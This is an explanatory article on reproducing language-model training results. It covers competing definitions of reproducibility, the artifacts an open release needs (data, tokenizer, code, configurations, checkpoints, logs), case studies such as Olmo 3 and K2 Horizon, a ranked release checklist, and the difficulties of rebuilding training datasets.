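# Reproducing machine-learning results: training recipes, published data and reproduction reports

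## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning result

A machine-learning result is reproducible when other people can obtain it again from what its authors published. The result can be a trained model, a test score, or a finding about training, for instance that a model learns more from one dataset than from another. Researchers often fail to reproduce results, even though people design and build the whole experimental apparatus. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, a report on a programme at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) trace the failures to causes such as inaccessible training data, vague descriptions of the training procedure, missing or faulty code, and selective reporting. Large language models add further obstacles, and knowing how developers make these models helps to show where the obstacles arise.

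### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers first collect text from the web, code, mathematical writing and other sources, remove duplicates, and choose a data mixture, which is the list of training datasets and the share each contributes. Training usually starts from random weights. The software takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and computes the loss, the error that training reduces. For a language model the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a perfect predictor would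 have a loss of zero. The software then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. The program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, start from a number called the seed. Developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training.

Training runs are large even for small models. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about two billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each update used 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 6.3 million tokens, so the whole run took roughly 220,000 updates.

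Most developers build a model in stages. Pretraining on bulk text is the longest. Midtraining continues on a smaller body of selected, high-quality data, typically while the developers lower the learning rate, the setting that governs how far each update moves the weights. Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant, using instructions paired with example answers, human or automated preferences between answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Some teams use more stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six, including a separate one for teaching the model to handle long documents, and the model's developers released a checkpoint from each. Evaluation comes last. An evaluation harness, software that gives the model benchmark questions and scores its answers, produces the numbers in the announcement.

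A recipe is the full set of instructions for training a model, from data mixture and architecture to settings, schedule, stages and code. Developers differ greatly in how much of it they publish. A closed model is available only as a hosted service. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, but the data and recipe may be secret. Luo and colleagues call a model open-recipe when its developers also release the training code, the configurations and a data mixture that others can reconstruct. A fully open release includes the weights, training data, training code and recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on one such model, sets the standard that outsiders should be able to retrace every stage from the released material.

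Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Its example is Meta's Llama family, which comes with code for running the models but none for training them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term "open-washing" for developers who gain the reputation or legal benefits of openness without its substance. Someone who has only the weights can rerun tests of the model but can't reproduce its training.

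### Competing definitions

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveyed definitions of reproducibility from across the sciences and found that authors use the same words for different things. Some use "reproducing a result" to mean recalculating a figure from the original data and programs, while others require new data and a new laboratory.

Computer scientists often follow the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose journals and conferences award badges to papers that pass certain checks. The definitions depend on who does the work and with what set-up. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result using the authors' own artifacts (code, scripts and datasets). Replicability means that an independent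 group can obtain it using artifacts "which they develop completely independently". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" that year, on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in other sciences. It did not change papers that already carried badges, so readers of older papers have to check the date to know which definitions apply.

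Pineau and colleagues instead use a grid based on whether the data and the analysis, including the code, stay the same.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same analysis** | Reproducible | Replicable |
| **Different analysis** | Robust | Generalisable |

The two schemes can give the same work different names. Suppose a team downloads a paper's dataset, ignores the authors' code, writes its own training program from the description, and gets the reported score. On the grid this result is robust, and Pineau and colleagues give reimplementation of the code as an example of robustness. Under the ACM's rules the result counts as reproduced. The current badge requires only that the second team worked "using, in part, artifacts provided by the author", as quoted in sysartifacts' *Badges*. The result cannot count as replicated, because the team took its dataset from the authors and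 the ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* lists input datasets among the artifacts.

Other cases fit neither ACM term well. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes rerunning the original authors' code on different machines and places this work somewhere between reproducibility and replicability. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) concerns studies that rely on hosted commercial models. If the provider has changed the model since the original study, a second team no longer has the same measuring system, but it hasn't built an independent one either.

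From here on, to *reproduce* a result means to obtain results consistent with the reported ones, using the authors' data and code where these exist. To *reimplement* a method means to rebuild it from its description, without the authors' code. What counts as consistent depends on what the team reproducing the result wants to know, so the definition of "reproduce" sets no fixed standard for it.

### Four targets

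Gundersen distinguishes an experiment's raw outcome, the analysis of that outcome and the conclusion people draw from it, and says a result can be reproduced at any of these levels. For language model training, it is convenient to separate four targets.

The strictest kind of reproduction is an **identical run**, in which every weight in the second model matches the original bit for bit. To check this, the original team publishes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and the second team compares it with its own. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this check but acknowledges that parallel computation and processor settings may make it impossible to guarantee identical results. Engineers hunting for a bug need identical runs because any difference between two runs then has a definite cause. Auditors also need them to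 prove that a published model came from the declared data and code. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, names much the same users for exact replay, but for running finished models rather than training them.

A **similar loss curve** is a weaker requirement. Two runs with different seeds or hardware will end with different weights, but if the recipe is the same, their losses should fall along nearly the same path. This check is most useful to a team rebuilding a recipe or moving it to new hardware, because the team can compare curves from the first hours, before paying for the full run. Losses are comparable only when both teams measure them on the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and a good pretraining curve does not guarantee good behaviour after post-training.

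People who are choosing a model for a product, or who need a baseline for their own method, mostly care about **similar scores**. They can tolerate different wording in the answers if accuracy stays within a margin they set beforehand. Verma found that switching on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation when prompts begin the same way, changed the generated text for 34 to 47 percent of prompts across three models. That would count as a failure if identical text were required, but the net change in accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, was close to zero.

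Finally, a reproduction can reach the **same conclusion**, such as that method A beats method B, even if the numbers differ. Researchers who want to build on a finding need this, as do readers who will act on it without running the model. Under the badge rules in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, exact agreement is neither required nor expected, but the differences must be within an acceptable tolerance and leave the paper's main claims standing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a study that reran published experiments, likewise counts a rerun as successful when its numbers differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion.

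The identical run should not be ranked above the other targets. Gundersen argues that when other people run the same program on the same hardware, they add only that somebody else pushed the button, which has "little if any value". On this view, a conclusion becomes more general as the second team relies less on the original material. Pineau and colleagues report a related objection to code sharing, that people who copy code also copy its mistakes. Both points are sound for judging whether a claim is true, but they are less useful for deciding what to do when a reproduction fails. A team whose own program gives a lower score cannot easily tell whether the claim is false or the program is wrong, and a working copy of the original run is the quickest way to find out.

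### A small example

A paper from 2026 shows how several of these targets can sit side by side in one release. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small models, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Parra then measured how well each model's internal activity predicts brain recordings of people taking in language. On one set of recordings the models trained on English beat the average of the code models by 0.053 in correlation. Parra supports three levels of reproduction:

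- From the released result files, anyone can recompute every reported statistic in minutes on an ordinary processor, without the models or the brain data.
- From the checkpoints, a person with a graphics processor (GPU) can score the models again and regenerate the result files.
- From the public training text, a person can retrain the models. Comparable runs took 10 to 11 hours per model on a single A40 GPU, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to convert the text into tokens.

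The recomputed statistics should match the paper's, and a mismatch would reveal an error in the statistics but not a flaw in the training. Retraining could reveal such a flaw, but Parra warns that results are not bit-identical across devices, so anyone who retrains has to aim for the same conclusion, that English is ahead of code by a similar margin. Retraining all 25 models would take about 250 to 275 GPU-hours, not counting tokenization, which is feasible for a patient student.

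The middle level is incomplete because Parra published checkpoints for only one seed, number 42, which covers five of the 25 models. The paper's statistical tests depend on the variation between seeds, so anyone who wants to check them starting from the models must first retrain the other 20. The five public models are also the worst documented. Parra prepared their data slightly differently and did not keep their training logs.

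### Why papers stopped sufficing

A conventional paper would have conveyed even less, because journals and conferences limit length and prose is imprecise. Gundersen calls written language "a poor replacement for code". The survey describes a team that tried to reproduce the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several necessary details missing from the AlphaGo paper. Even when a description is correct, different implementations of the same algorithm can produce markedly different results.

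Cost is a separate obstacle that better documentation does not remove. Pineau and colleagues noted that some experiments need so much computation that no reviewer could repeat them, although they added that other teams had reproduced both AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. Costs have since grown. Luo and colleagues estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a small model with an open recipe, would cost about $719,000 at hardware rental prices. Their own recipe produces a somewhat smaller model, with two billion parameters, for about $6,900, so costs can fall, but a model of that size is far from the frontier.

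Then developers began to withhold the information itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) from OpenAI discloses that the model is a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It omits the model size, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could question the hosted model and score its answers, but they could not attempt an identical training run or try to obtain a similar loss curve.

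In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho credits the rapid progress of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", a combination of shared data, shared code that others can re-execute exactly, and open competition on common tasks with a public leaderboard. "Frictionless" means that a researcher can fetch everything with a line of code and start running another team's experiment within minutes. Donoho contrasts this with reproducibility "in principle", where researchers share some code and data and leave the rest to the paper. Those who try to follow such a paper run into undocumented steps and unstated human decisions, and can't be sure they will succeed.

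In the essay's argument, competitors without shared data have no common basis for comparison. Without shared code, as in the Netflix prize for predicting film ratings, they can see who won but cannot build on the winning method. The competition produces a single number that many people care about, which gives them a reason to reproduce it. Not everyone agreed that the field had reached this state. The journal that printed the essay ran 16 discussions beside it, and *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists one by Lorena Barba titled "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

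Donoho complained that the large laboratories, except Meta, often shared neither data nor models. Meta itself released Llama without its training code. Donoho expected the closed laboratories' lead to be temporary, because spending more on computation would soon stop bringing improvements. That forecast now looks wrong. In *The World Is Something We Make*, which argues for a return to fully open development, Recht (2026) describes a field that has turned sharply towards secrecy and a technology that has still become more impressive than Recht ever imagined. This weakens the claim that fast progress depends on open exchange, but outsiders still cannot retrace a training run whose data and code are secret.

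## What a model release must contain to be reproducible

If a release leaves something out, someone rebuilding the language model can get stuck at any step, from collecting the text to testing the result. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. A few teams publish nearly everything. Two of the largest such releases are Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, and K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

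### Data, tokenizer and mixture

Anyone rebuilding a model first needs the raw training text, or directions for getting the same text again. Directions are enough when somebody else keeps the text in a stable archive. Most of the pretraining data in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, came from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But Ai2 also collected 238 million PDFs with a crawler that started from academic sites, and a second crawl would find dead links and new papers. When a developer gathers text with its own crawl, it has to publish the files, as far as copyright and privacy law allow. Without the text or a way to get it again, nobody can retrain the model or check whether the training data contained the test questions.

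Filtering code matters because filters remove most of the text. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, repetition, extreme lengths and languages other than English cut these to about 38.8 billion, and three rounds of deduplication left 9.7 billion, under 4 percent of the original. Two teams that start with the same web snapshots but write their own filters will therefore train on different text.

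A release must include any trained models that its code calls. Ai2, for example, publishes the small classifiers it uses to sort web pages by topic and quality. Filters also change during a project. An early version of Ai2's tool for removing test questions from training data missed questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing fault. The tool's repository has configuration files for both the early and final versions, so outsiders can reproduce either.

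The tokenizer is a small file, but the weights are useless without it, because the model receives text only as token numbers. It also determines how much text fits into a given number of tokens. The K2 Team's technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models in which the smallest has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others have 250,624. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more pieces, so in one training stage the team gave the smallest model sequences of 40k tokens instead of the 32k used for the others, to avoid cutting off the ends of documents.

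A chat model's release must also include its chat template, which marks who is speaking in a conversation. Ettinger and colleagues tested midtraining data containing a template's special tokens, which were absent from the pretraining data. The model's GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because it put these tokens into its answers and the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02.

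A rebuilder who has the right documents still needs to know how often the model saw each one. Ai2 publishes a pool of 9.3 trillion cleaned tokens and, separately, the mix of 5.9 trillion that it drew from the pool for training. The mix includes only about half of the pool's web text, but the pool's 137 billion tokens of code become 409 billion in the mix, so the average code file appears three times. In two experimental midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, the choice of mix had a large effect on scores on Ai2's group of mathematics tests. The model trained on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8, while the one trained on a mix heavy in web text and general questions scored 27.5. A rebuilder who doesn't know the original mix can't tell whether a low score comes from a faulty program or the wrong proportions.

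The order of the data matters too, particularly when a run does not use the whole mix. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped after 5.5 trillion of the 5.9 trillion tokens in its mix, so anyone who reproduces the run but shuffles the documents differently will leave out a different 7 percent.

### Code and settings

Even a model's equations can be incomplete without its code. Most K2 Horizon models use a step called grouped RMSNorm. It splits the numbers that represent a token into groups and rescales each number *x* by the typical magnitude of its own group:

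*y* = *x* / √(mean of *x*² over the group + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With *d* numbers in a group, no output can exceed √*d*, and the K2 Team found that this limit makes training more stable. The team left the usual trainable scaling factor out of its equations "for simplicity", so a reader has to check the code to see how the model handles it.

The code also needs pinned versions of the libraries it depends on, because an update can change a default setting or break the program. Models in the same family may need different versions. The model card (download page) for a compressed copy of IFM's largest model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists version 4.57.6 of the Transformers library as the one IFM tested. The card for the 7-billion-parameter model, *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, lists version 5.15.0. Data tools need pinned versions too. Ai2 converted its PDFs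 to text with versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53 of its own extraction program, so no single version would recreate the whole dataset.

Each training stage needs its own full configuration, including batch size, sequence length, number of updates and learning rate schedule, because developers' choices vary too much for a rebuilder to guess. Ettinger and colleagues compared how much text other teams used to teach their models to handle long documents. The amounts ranged from under 20 billion tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. SmolLM3, a small model with a published playbook, used 100 billion, and the Swiss model Apertus used 225 billion. The timing of this stage also varies. Meta placed it before midtraining in Llama 3.1, while in GLM 4.5 it came after the first step of post-training.

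Prose summaries of training settings can mislead. The K2 Team writes that two K2 Horizon models were trained on the same data "with identical settings". One has 32 billion parameters, and the other is a sparse model that uses only part of its weights for each token. But the team's settings table lists their peak learning rates as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴. Anyone who relied on the prose description to reproduce both models would get one learning rate wrong by a factor of nearly three.

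Some steps happen between training runs, so they may not appear in any run's configuration file. For instance, midtraining of the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model starts from the average of four pretraining checkpoints, saved 4,000 updates apart. This averaging replaces the usual lowering of the learning rate at the end of pretraining, so a reproduction that started from the last checkpoint alone would include neither step.

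Anyone reproducing a model without its training settings has to find them again through trial runs. It also helps if the developer explains how to choose them for other model sizes, since few outsiders can afford to train at the original size. In the K2 Team's small experiments, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of weights active for each token. The 32-billion-parameter model has 4.6 times as many active weights as the 7-billion-parameter one, so the rule predicts a learning rate 2.1 times lower. The team used exactly half the smaller model's rate.

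### Checkpoints and logs

A checkpoint that contains only weights is enough to run the model but not to continue the original training exactly. K2 Horizon's developers used AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns the computed slope of the loss into a change of weights). For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average *m* of the slope *g* and a running average *v* of its square:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*  
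*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

The optimizer moves each weight in proportion to *m*/√*v*, where *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square, and also pulls the weight slightly towards zero. These averages are the optimizer state. If a release omits them, anyone resuming training has to restart them from zero, and the new run departs from the old one at the first update. An exact continuation also needs the position in the data and the state of the random number generators.

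For most experiments, losing these averages matters little. With the K2 Team's values of 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂, they mostly reflect the last 10 to 20 updates, so further training soon rebuilds them. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take eight bytes per weight, or about 280 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 70 gigabytes for the weights themselves. Storing them for all 69 published checkpoints of that model would take 19 terabytes, almost as much as the family's entire published training data. The K2 Team saved optimizer state on its cluster during training, but *K2-Horizon* does not list it among the released artifacts.

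Training logs contain the original loss curve, which can be compared with the curve from a new run. Without them, the first sign of a faulty run may be a bad score at the end. Logs can also show where the developers intervened, which the configuration file alone would not. K2 Horizon's training system monitors the loss and can restart a run or return it to an earlier checkpoint, and the team had to roll back the largest model's pretraining after sudden jumps in the loss.

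A run can match the published loss curve and still be wrong. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes LightningLM, a family of models trained on single machines with eight GPUs. Shravan built the largest, with 120 billion parameters, by repeatedly enlarging a small trained model and continuing its training. Several mistakes in this process broke something essential but still produced a plausible loss or checkpoint. Shravan also marks which claims rest on released artifacts, which rest on saved logs, and which readers have to take on trust because the records of those training sessions never reached durable storage.

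### Post-training data and evaluation settings

Post-training often ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program therefore defines what the model learns. If two teams use the same mathematics problems but one team's checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format, their models will learn different habits. For K2 Horizon's largest model, the developers used this method to train five separate specialists, in settings such as a search engine or a simulated user, and then merged the specialists' weights. Another team would need the tasks, settings, scoring code and merging procedure to repeat this.

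Some developers publish the programs that generate their training data rather than the data itself. The K2 Team lists five datasets, all for pretraining, and says that outsiders can regenerate the midtraining and post-training data with its released pipelines. LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct*, which covers the previous model, links to named datasets for midtraining and for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training that uses example answers.

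Regenerated data can differ in quality from the original. Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 wanted to use SwallowMath and SwallowCode, two published datasets of mathematics pages and Python code rewritten by a language model. Because of licence restrictions, they generated their own versions using the published procedures. In short test runs, their mathematics version raised the MATH benchmark score by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original. Their code version raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by only 5.0 points, against 10.3. A team that regenerates K2 Horizon's later data should expect similar uncertainty about its quality.

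Finally, a release should specify the settings and exact checkpoint used for each score. IFM recommends running the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model at high reasoning effort with room for at least 32,768 output tokens, because a shorter limit can cut off the reasoning before the answer. For two benchmarks, the K2 Team took its scores for the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models from later checkpoints, which it had trained to avoid repetitive loops. In its model card, IFM tells users to pin a revision when reproducibility matters, because the default download can change.

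### Rerunning Olmo 3

Ai2 calls the complete set of parts the model flow, which its November 2025 launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, defines as "every stage, checkpoint, dataset, and dependency required to create and modify" a model. The Olmo 3 models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained each base model into a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. For the RL-Zero versions, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, without the other parts of post-training.

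The Think model is trained in six stages. These include direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the rewards are based on checks by a program or another model.

| Stage | Dataset | Tokens, 7B model | Tokens, 32B model | Time for the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion | About 44.5 days |
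| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion | Two runs of 100 billion | About 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion | 100 billion | About 1 day |
| SFT | Dolci Think SFT | – | – | About 2 days |
| DPO | Dolci Think DPO | – | – | 18 hours of training, spread over several days |
| RLVR | Dolci Think RL | – | – | About 5 days |

To rerun the 32-billion-parameter version, a team would proceed as follows:

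1. Train on Dolma 3 Mix with OLMo-core, Ai2's training program. The learning rate climbs to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 updates and then falls along a cosine curve. Ai2 planned the curve for 5.93 trillion tokens but ended the run at 5.5 trillion, so the rate never quite reached its planned minimum.
2. Midtrain twice from the same starting point with different seeds, then average the two sets of weights. The averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the two separate ones.
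3. Continue on a mix of one third long documents and two thirds midtraining data, which extends the text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Average the checkpoints from updates 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921.
4. Apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order with Open Instruct, Ai2's post-training code. The order matters, because Ai2 gained more from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT.
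5. Score the result with OLMES, Ai2's evaluation suite.

Some details of the smaller model's training can't be inferred from its finished weights. Ai2 first planned its learning rate schedule for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to cover the whole mix. Ai2 also used a single midtraining run for this model, because averaging several runs had brought no similar gain at that size.

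The team could check the rerun after each stage, because Ettinger and colleagues report scores for every stage. On their group of mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after the long-context stage. Midtraining added 36.3 points while using under 2 percent of the tokens. A rebuilder whose model ends up weak at mathematics should therefore check midtraining first, and can do so without repeating pretraining by starting from Ai2's pretraining checkpoint.

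The full project took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which Ai2 estimates cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining proper used about 977,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.95 million at that rate. A team repeating the work could save part of the remainder, for example by using the best of the four learning rates Ai2 tried in SFT instead of testing all four.

Even so, an identical run would be difficult. Ai2 describes the published training mixes as reconstructions of what its program sampled during the runs. They cover all the tokens the model trained on, which should be enough to produce a similar loss curve, but a bit-for-bit match would also require the original order and the same numerical behaviour on the GPUs.

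Anyone reproducing a model must also choose which version to aim for. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extended run made more passes over the same dataset, and the model gained over 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Someone who stopped where the original run ended would get a noticeably weaker model, even if they made no mistakes.

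### What other releases contain

Ai2 had published on this scale before. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints released for the previous generation. Ai2 also counts Apertus as a fully open base model. Ettinger and colleagues could score Apertus checkpoints saved after 12, 13.5 and 15 trillion training tokens.

LightningLM's release is narrower. Shravan lists the models, tokenizer and training code as released, but no training data. Users can train a model of the same design on their own text, but they can't reproduce the original. This makes one of the paper's main claims hard to test. Shravan reserved a fixed share of every batch for material that an automatic data selector would have discarded, including text in Indian languages, and credits this rule for the model's ability in those languages. To check this explanation, another team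 would have to train with and without the rule on the same data.

| Release | Training data | Code | Checkpoints and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (2025) | All stages | Training, data processing, evaluation | Thousands of checkpoints; logs |
| Apertus (2025) | Public | Public | Checkpoints from several phases of pretraining |
| K2-V2 (2025) | Pretraining, midtraining and SFT | Training, evaluation | Checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining |
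| Olmo 3 (2025) | All stages, plus the larger pools behind the base-model mixes | Training, data processing, evaluation | Checkpoints from every stage; logs for both sizes |
| LightningLM (June 2026) | None listed | Training | Trained models |
| K2 Horizon (September 2026) | 21.6 terabytes for pretraining; generating programs for later stages | 17 repositories for data, training and evaluation | 380 checkpoints; logs of 58 runs |

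The K2 Horizon row describes the release as it stood in November 2026 and would have looked different in September. When MBZUAI (2026) launched the family on 3 September, it announced that every model was fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology. But according to IFM's card for the largest model, only the final checkpoint was out, and the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints would follow. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that the training data were still missing. Ai2 has made a similar promise on a smaller scale in its model card *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, which marks the logs as "coming soon". Anyone planning a rebuild should open each link before relying on the announcement.

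### Uses beyond a rerun

Few people will repeat a run that costs millions of dollars, but many can use its checkpoints and logs. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one architecture and one training recipe. The models are hybrids. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that a hybrid combines the attention layers of a Transformer, which are good at recalling exact details from earlier text, with recurrent layers, which track a changing state with less computation. Researchers have long used Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, to study how models learn, but in Ai2's view language models have changed substantially since then.

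Olmicro includes checkpoints from throughout training, along with code, logs, evaluation results and shorter experiments on the architecture. With the checkpoints, researchers can see when an ability appears and whether it appears earlier in larger models. They can also resume training from an intermediate checkpoint, change one part of the recipe and compare the result with the original run. They only have to rerun the training after that checkpoint, and because the two runs are identical up to that point, the change is the most likely cause of any difference larger than random variation.

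Small models score no better than chance on many mathematics, programming and multiple-choice tests, so a real improvement may not show in their scores. To detect such improvements, Ettinger and colleagues measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, using the loss on the answer's text per byte instead of per token. This measure improves gradually, long before the model starts to answer correctly.

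Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can also show how noisy a benchmark is. A model changes little in the last steps of training, so if its score jumps between those checkpoints, the movement is mostly noise. To measure this noise, Ettinger and colleagues scored the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They dropped some benchmarks, including the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, on which models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

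Two pairs of models in the K2 Horizon family saw identical batches of data. Where architecture is the main difference within a pair, differences in score are evidence of its effect. The 36-billion-parameter sparse model uses about one seventh as many weights for each token as the 32-billion-parameter dense model, and it finished pretraining 1.2 to 3.7 points behind on four common benchmarks. The two models had different learning rates, so the gap may not be due to architecture alone. Outsiders can see this only because the team published the settings.

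Some studies of a model require its published training data as well as its weights. Ai2 says its open artifacts have helped independent researchers find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, trace where a model's reasoning comes from, and detect the reuse of human-written text. For instance, a researcher has to search the text a model was trained on to show that it reuses someone's writing.

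Hidden data can also undermine research on training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved open-weight models even when the rewards were meaningless. Ettinger and colleagues cite one possible explanation, which is that midtraining had already included the test questions, so almost any further training helped the models recall the answers. Nobody can rule this out if the training data is undisclosed. Ai2 made the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 for such experiments and removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning tasks and the earlier training data.

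### A ranked checklist

A developer who cannot publish everything at once can work down the following list, which puts the parts that help the most people first. Each entry assumes that the ones above it have been published.

1. **Final weights, tokenizer, chat template and evaluation settings.** Anyone with suitable hardware can check the reported scores and build on the model.
2. **The training mix for each stage, as files or exact directions.** Researchers can search for test questions and copied text, and can reuse the data in their own models. This needs storage and permission but no training run.
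3. **Training code and the full configuration of every stage, including any averaging between stages.** Together with the data, these make retraining possible and let other teams aim for a similar loss curve.
4. **Logs.** They take up little space and can save a rebuilder weeks of computing on a faulty run.
5. **A checkpoint from the end of each stage.** A team with a small budget can repeat only the stage it cares about, and a team whose rerun has failed can find out where.
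6. **Post-training tasks, reward code and merging procedure.** Others can now reproduce the assistant as well as the base model. For a developer whose main claim concerns reasoning or the use of tools, this belongs in third place.
7. **Filtering code and the unfiltered or unmixed data pools.** Researchers can change the filters or proportions and test whether the conclusions survive.
8. **Frequent checkpoints within each stage.** These serve people who study how models learn more than people who want to rebuild one.
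9. **Optimizer state, exact data order and a frozen software environment.** They are necessary for an identical run and for exact continuation from a checkpoint. Library versions are the exception in this group: they cost nothing to write down and should accompany the code from the start.

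## Publishing the training data, and why most developers do not

A developer can publish the text a model learned from, a list of where to find it, code that filters it from a public web archive, or only a description. The less the developer publishes, the more a rebuild depends on websites, archives and models that others can change or shut down.

### How a rebuilt dataset goes wrong

Publishing the text itself is safest, because a second team can download the same files and compare hashes. But files can disappear, and *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did. Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used for training, came down after a takedown notice under US copyright law. So did the copy of the MATH benchmark on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Anyone who kept a copy can rerun the old experiments but may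 not be free to share it. If the original developer published hashes, two teams with private copies can at least confirm that they have the same files.

A developer who publishes a list of web addresses avoids distributing other people's work, but the pages soon begin to change or disappear. Dead links are easy to notice, but a rewritten page returns new text without any error, so the list also needs a hash of every document to detect changes. Websites also restrict crawling. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, an older web dataset used to train many models, and that 5 percent of it was off limits altogether. The restrictions fell most heavily on high-quality sources, so a second crawl would lose more high-quality pages than low-quality ones.

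Some missing data should not be restored, even for an exact rerun. LAION, a large dataset of links to captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Its maintainers withdrew it in 2023 and released a version without the suspected material in 2024. A team reproducing an older model trained on LAION therefore has to accept a slightly different dataset.

Code that filters Common Crawl does not depend on live websites, because the archive keeps its old snapshots. When a rebuild fails, the usual cause is a different version of the data or the filtering tools. The name "Common Crawl" alone does not identify a dataset, since developers can use different snapshots. NVIDIA, for example, added eight snapshots from 2024 and 2025 for the second edition of its English web collection. Deduplication deletes a page if a copy exists anywhere in the collection, so one extra snapshot can alter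 which pages survive from all the others. A typical quality filter uses a classifier to score every page and keeps those above a threshold. If the maintainers retrain the classifier under the same name, the filter keeps some pages near the threshold that it previously removed, and removes others that it kept.

Reproducing synthetic text also depends on access to the model that generated it. NVIDIA used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to rephrase web pages for the same collection. Another team can still download that model and run the same prompts, although random sampling will produce different wording. If the text came from a hosted model that the provider has since retired, nobody can repeat the step, and other teams need the saved output. Even a published procedure may not be enough, as Ai2 found when it regenerated SwallowCode.

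A dataset is hardest to rebuild faithfully when the developer publishes only a description of it. For example, NVIDIA discloses that a component of its training data named Crawl++ consists of OpenWebText, BigScience and Reddit datasets. A reader can gather similar text but cannot tell whether it is the same text.

### Recovering code from a list of files

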